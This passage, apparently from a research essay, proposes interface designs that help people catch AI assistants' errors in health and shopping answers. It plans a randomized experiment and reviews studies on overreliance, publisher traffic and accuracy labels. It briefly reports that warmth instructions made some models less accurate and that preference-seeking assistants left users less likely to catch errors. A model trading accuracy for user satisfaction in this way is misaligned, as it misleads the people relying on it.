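| 1: Recommendation | A tick or cross beside each of her requirements, such as fitting a 50 cm shelf (untested) | People often accepted recommendations that broke a requirement |
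| 1: Recommendation | Red on any measurement the tool doubts, and no color on the rest | Red marks helped car shoppers catch the tool's mistakes |
| 1: Recommendation | Whatever tone she has chosen, if it doesn't change the answers | Instructions to be warm made some models less accurate |
| 2: One measurement | Tapping a number opens the manufacturer's figure (untested) | A check has to take seconds to be worth her time |
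| 3: Payment | One confirmation with the price and return deadline, and no earlier pause | Pauses mostly cost right answers when a tool is accurate |

The red marks are better suited to a microwave's width than to a medical claim, because one page is enough to verify the width. The second screen shows the manufacturer's figure instead of a new answer from the model, because the model might repeat its mistake.

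### A test of the health design

The comparison version should give the same answers in an ordinary layout, with several paragraphs, a link after most sentences and a standing disclaimer. A smaller group with a search page and no AI answer would show how well people do without AI. Everyone would answer 20 health questions that medical reviews have settled, and the correct answer would be "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. Participants in the AI groups would see the AI's reply before giving their own answer, since answering first may itself make them follow the AI less.

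The researchers randomly assign each person to a realistic error rate, with two of the 20 answers wrong, or a raised one, with ten wrong. The test needs both rates because people may be warier of a tool that is often wrong. If the new design reduces the share of wrong answers people accept from 50% to 40%, the test would need about 250 people per version at the realistic rate and 145 at the raised rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between one person's judgments.

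Some wrong answers in the test should come from pages the AI misread, and others from pages that are inaccurate. The passage on the second screen should expose a misreading, but it will seem to confirm an error that comes from the page itself, so a test with only misread pages would make the design look better than it is.

The researchers would record:

- **Accuracy.** They report the share of right answers people reject and the share of wrong answers they accept, never only the two combined.
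- **Checking.** The test page logs which passages and links people open and what they look up on a built-in search page. The browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used put many people off, and some of those who stayed may have used another browser window to avoid tracking. A log confined to the test page misses outside searches, so the researchers also ask about those.
- **Time.** They measure seconds per question, including questions on which the AI was right.
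- **Trust.** They ask about it separately, because *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check more only when they trust less.

Participants then use their version for their own questions for six weeks and repeat the test with new questions. There is reason to expect a change. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they had. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* presents "learned dependency" as one way habitual use affects how people judge health information.

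*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that when people could answer questions about a video by watching it or by asking an AI, more of them went straight to the AI over three rounds. When the AI began to give false answers, the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones, but most people still didn't check.

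Researchers should plant errors only in the test questions and explain them to participants afterward. When participants ask their own health questions, the answers must come unaltered from the real tool.

The new design is better only if

wrong acceptances prevented × harm of each > extra right answers rejected × harm of each

Suppose the design lowers the share of wrong answers people accept from 60% to 40% and raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 10%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, that prevents two wrong acceptances per 100 answers and adds 4.5 wrong rejections. The design would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In the acupuncture example, the woman stood to lose $400 by accepting a wrong answer and $300 by rejecting a right one, a ratio of only 1.3, so the design would not be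 worthwhile. It would be for a drug dose that did nine times as much harm when wrong as good when right. The team should set the ratio of harms before it sees the results.

Other results would count against the design. If people rejected both right and wrong answers more often, by about the same amount, the design would only have made them warier. If they opened more passages but caught no more errors, the extra checking would waste their time. The team should also drop or change the design if the benefit was gone after six weeks, or if many more people stopped using it than stopped using the comparison version.

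### Who bears the costs

Checks take users' time. If the health design adds 20 seconds to each answer and prevents two bad decisions per 100, users together spend about 17 minutes for each one prevented. That is little time to spend preventing a bad decision about a $400 course of treatment. But each user notices the delay every time and may never learn which decision it improved.

A company that judges designs by speed and satisfaction will therefore tend to favor those that discourage checking. When an assistant asked users about their preferences, they were more satisfied with it and less likely to catch its errors. An objective manner left users less satisfied than the default manner did. Microsoft argues that overreliance can also be bad for business, because it can lead people to lose trust in a product and abandon it. This argument is strongest where users discover errors, which happens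 more readily with computer code than with advice about back pain.

Too much friction can also drive users away, and an assistant's safeguards don't protect people who have switched to a less careful one. When Agarwal and Sen redirected some participants to Google's AI Mode, many dropped out, and many others tried to get around the change with other browser extensions. They were avoiding a chat interface rather than a pause or a warning, but their behavior shows how readily people abandon a search tool they don't want.

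AI Overviews can also harm publishers. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results but not on ads, and that links inside overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. Xu and colleagues found that Google's own ads appeared on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview, and that at least half of the pages cited in overviews depended partly on display advertising. Google can therefore still earn ad income from a search that sends no reader to the source.

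UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the publication cut 21% of its staff. Google launched AI Overviews only in 2024, so they can't explain the whole fall. But if publishers close or withhold their work, users will have fewer independent pages to check an AI's answer against.

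Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent. The health design does this, but it may not help publishers much, because a reader who sees the key passage on the screen has less reason to visit the page it came from.

### Telling people how good a system is

Companies could also compete on accuracy if buyers could see it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for correct decisions and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

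Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems also scored well on it. A final group of 30 saw both accuracy and the quality of the training data, which together identified every bad system. The table shows how often people who delegated chose a bad system. The last row is calculated from the mix of systems.

| | 3 of 10 systems bad | 6 of 10 bad | 9 of 10 bad |
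|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 32.1% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy label | 5.5% | 34.6% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy and data quality | – | – | 7.7% |
| Picking at random among systems with a high accuracy label | 12.5% | 33.3% | 75.0% |

The accuracy label helped people avoid bad systems. When bad systems were in the minority, people got about one more decision in ten right. The label helped less as bad systems became more common, and the last row points to a simple explanation for most of this decline. When nine systems in ten are bad, most of those with a high accuracy label are bad too, so even someone who follows the label perfectly will usually pick a bad system. Erlei and colleagues suggest instead that people used the label less well as bad systems became more common, perhaps because it took more mental effort.

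The label didn't change how often people delegated. Across the groups that saw only names and those that saw accuracy labels, people delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, which was too few, and 33% when nine were bad, which was too many. Even people with full information, who could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as reasons, but didn't test them.

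For an assistant, the equivalent might be a line beside the question box showing the assistant's score on an independent test of health answers. This could help the woman choose between two assistants, but it wouldn't show her which answers are wrong. Companies also have a reason to publish only the tests on which they do well. Erlei and colleagues therefore recommend short labels in a standard format that sellers can't manipulate, placed where people decide.
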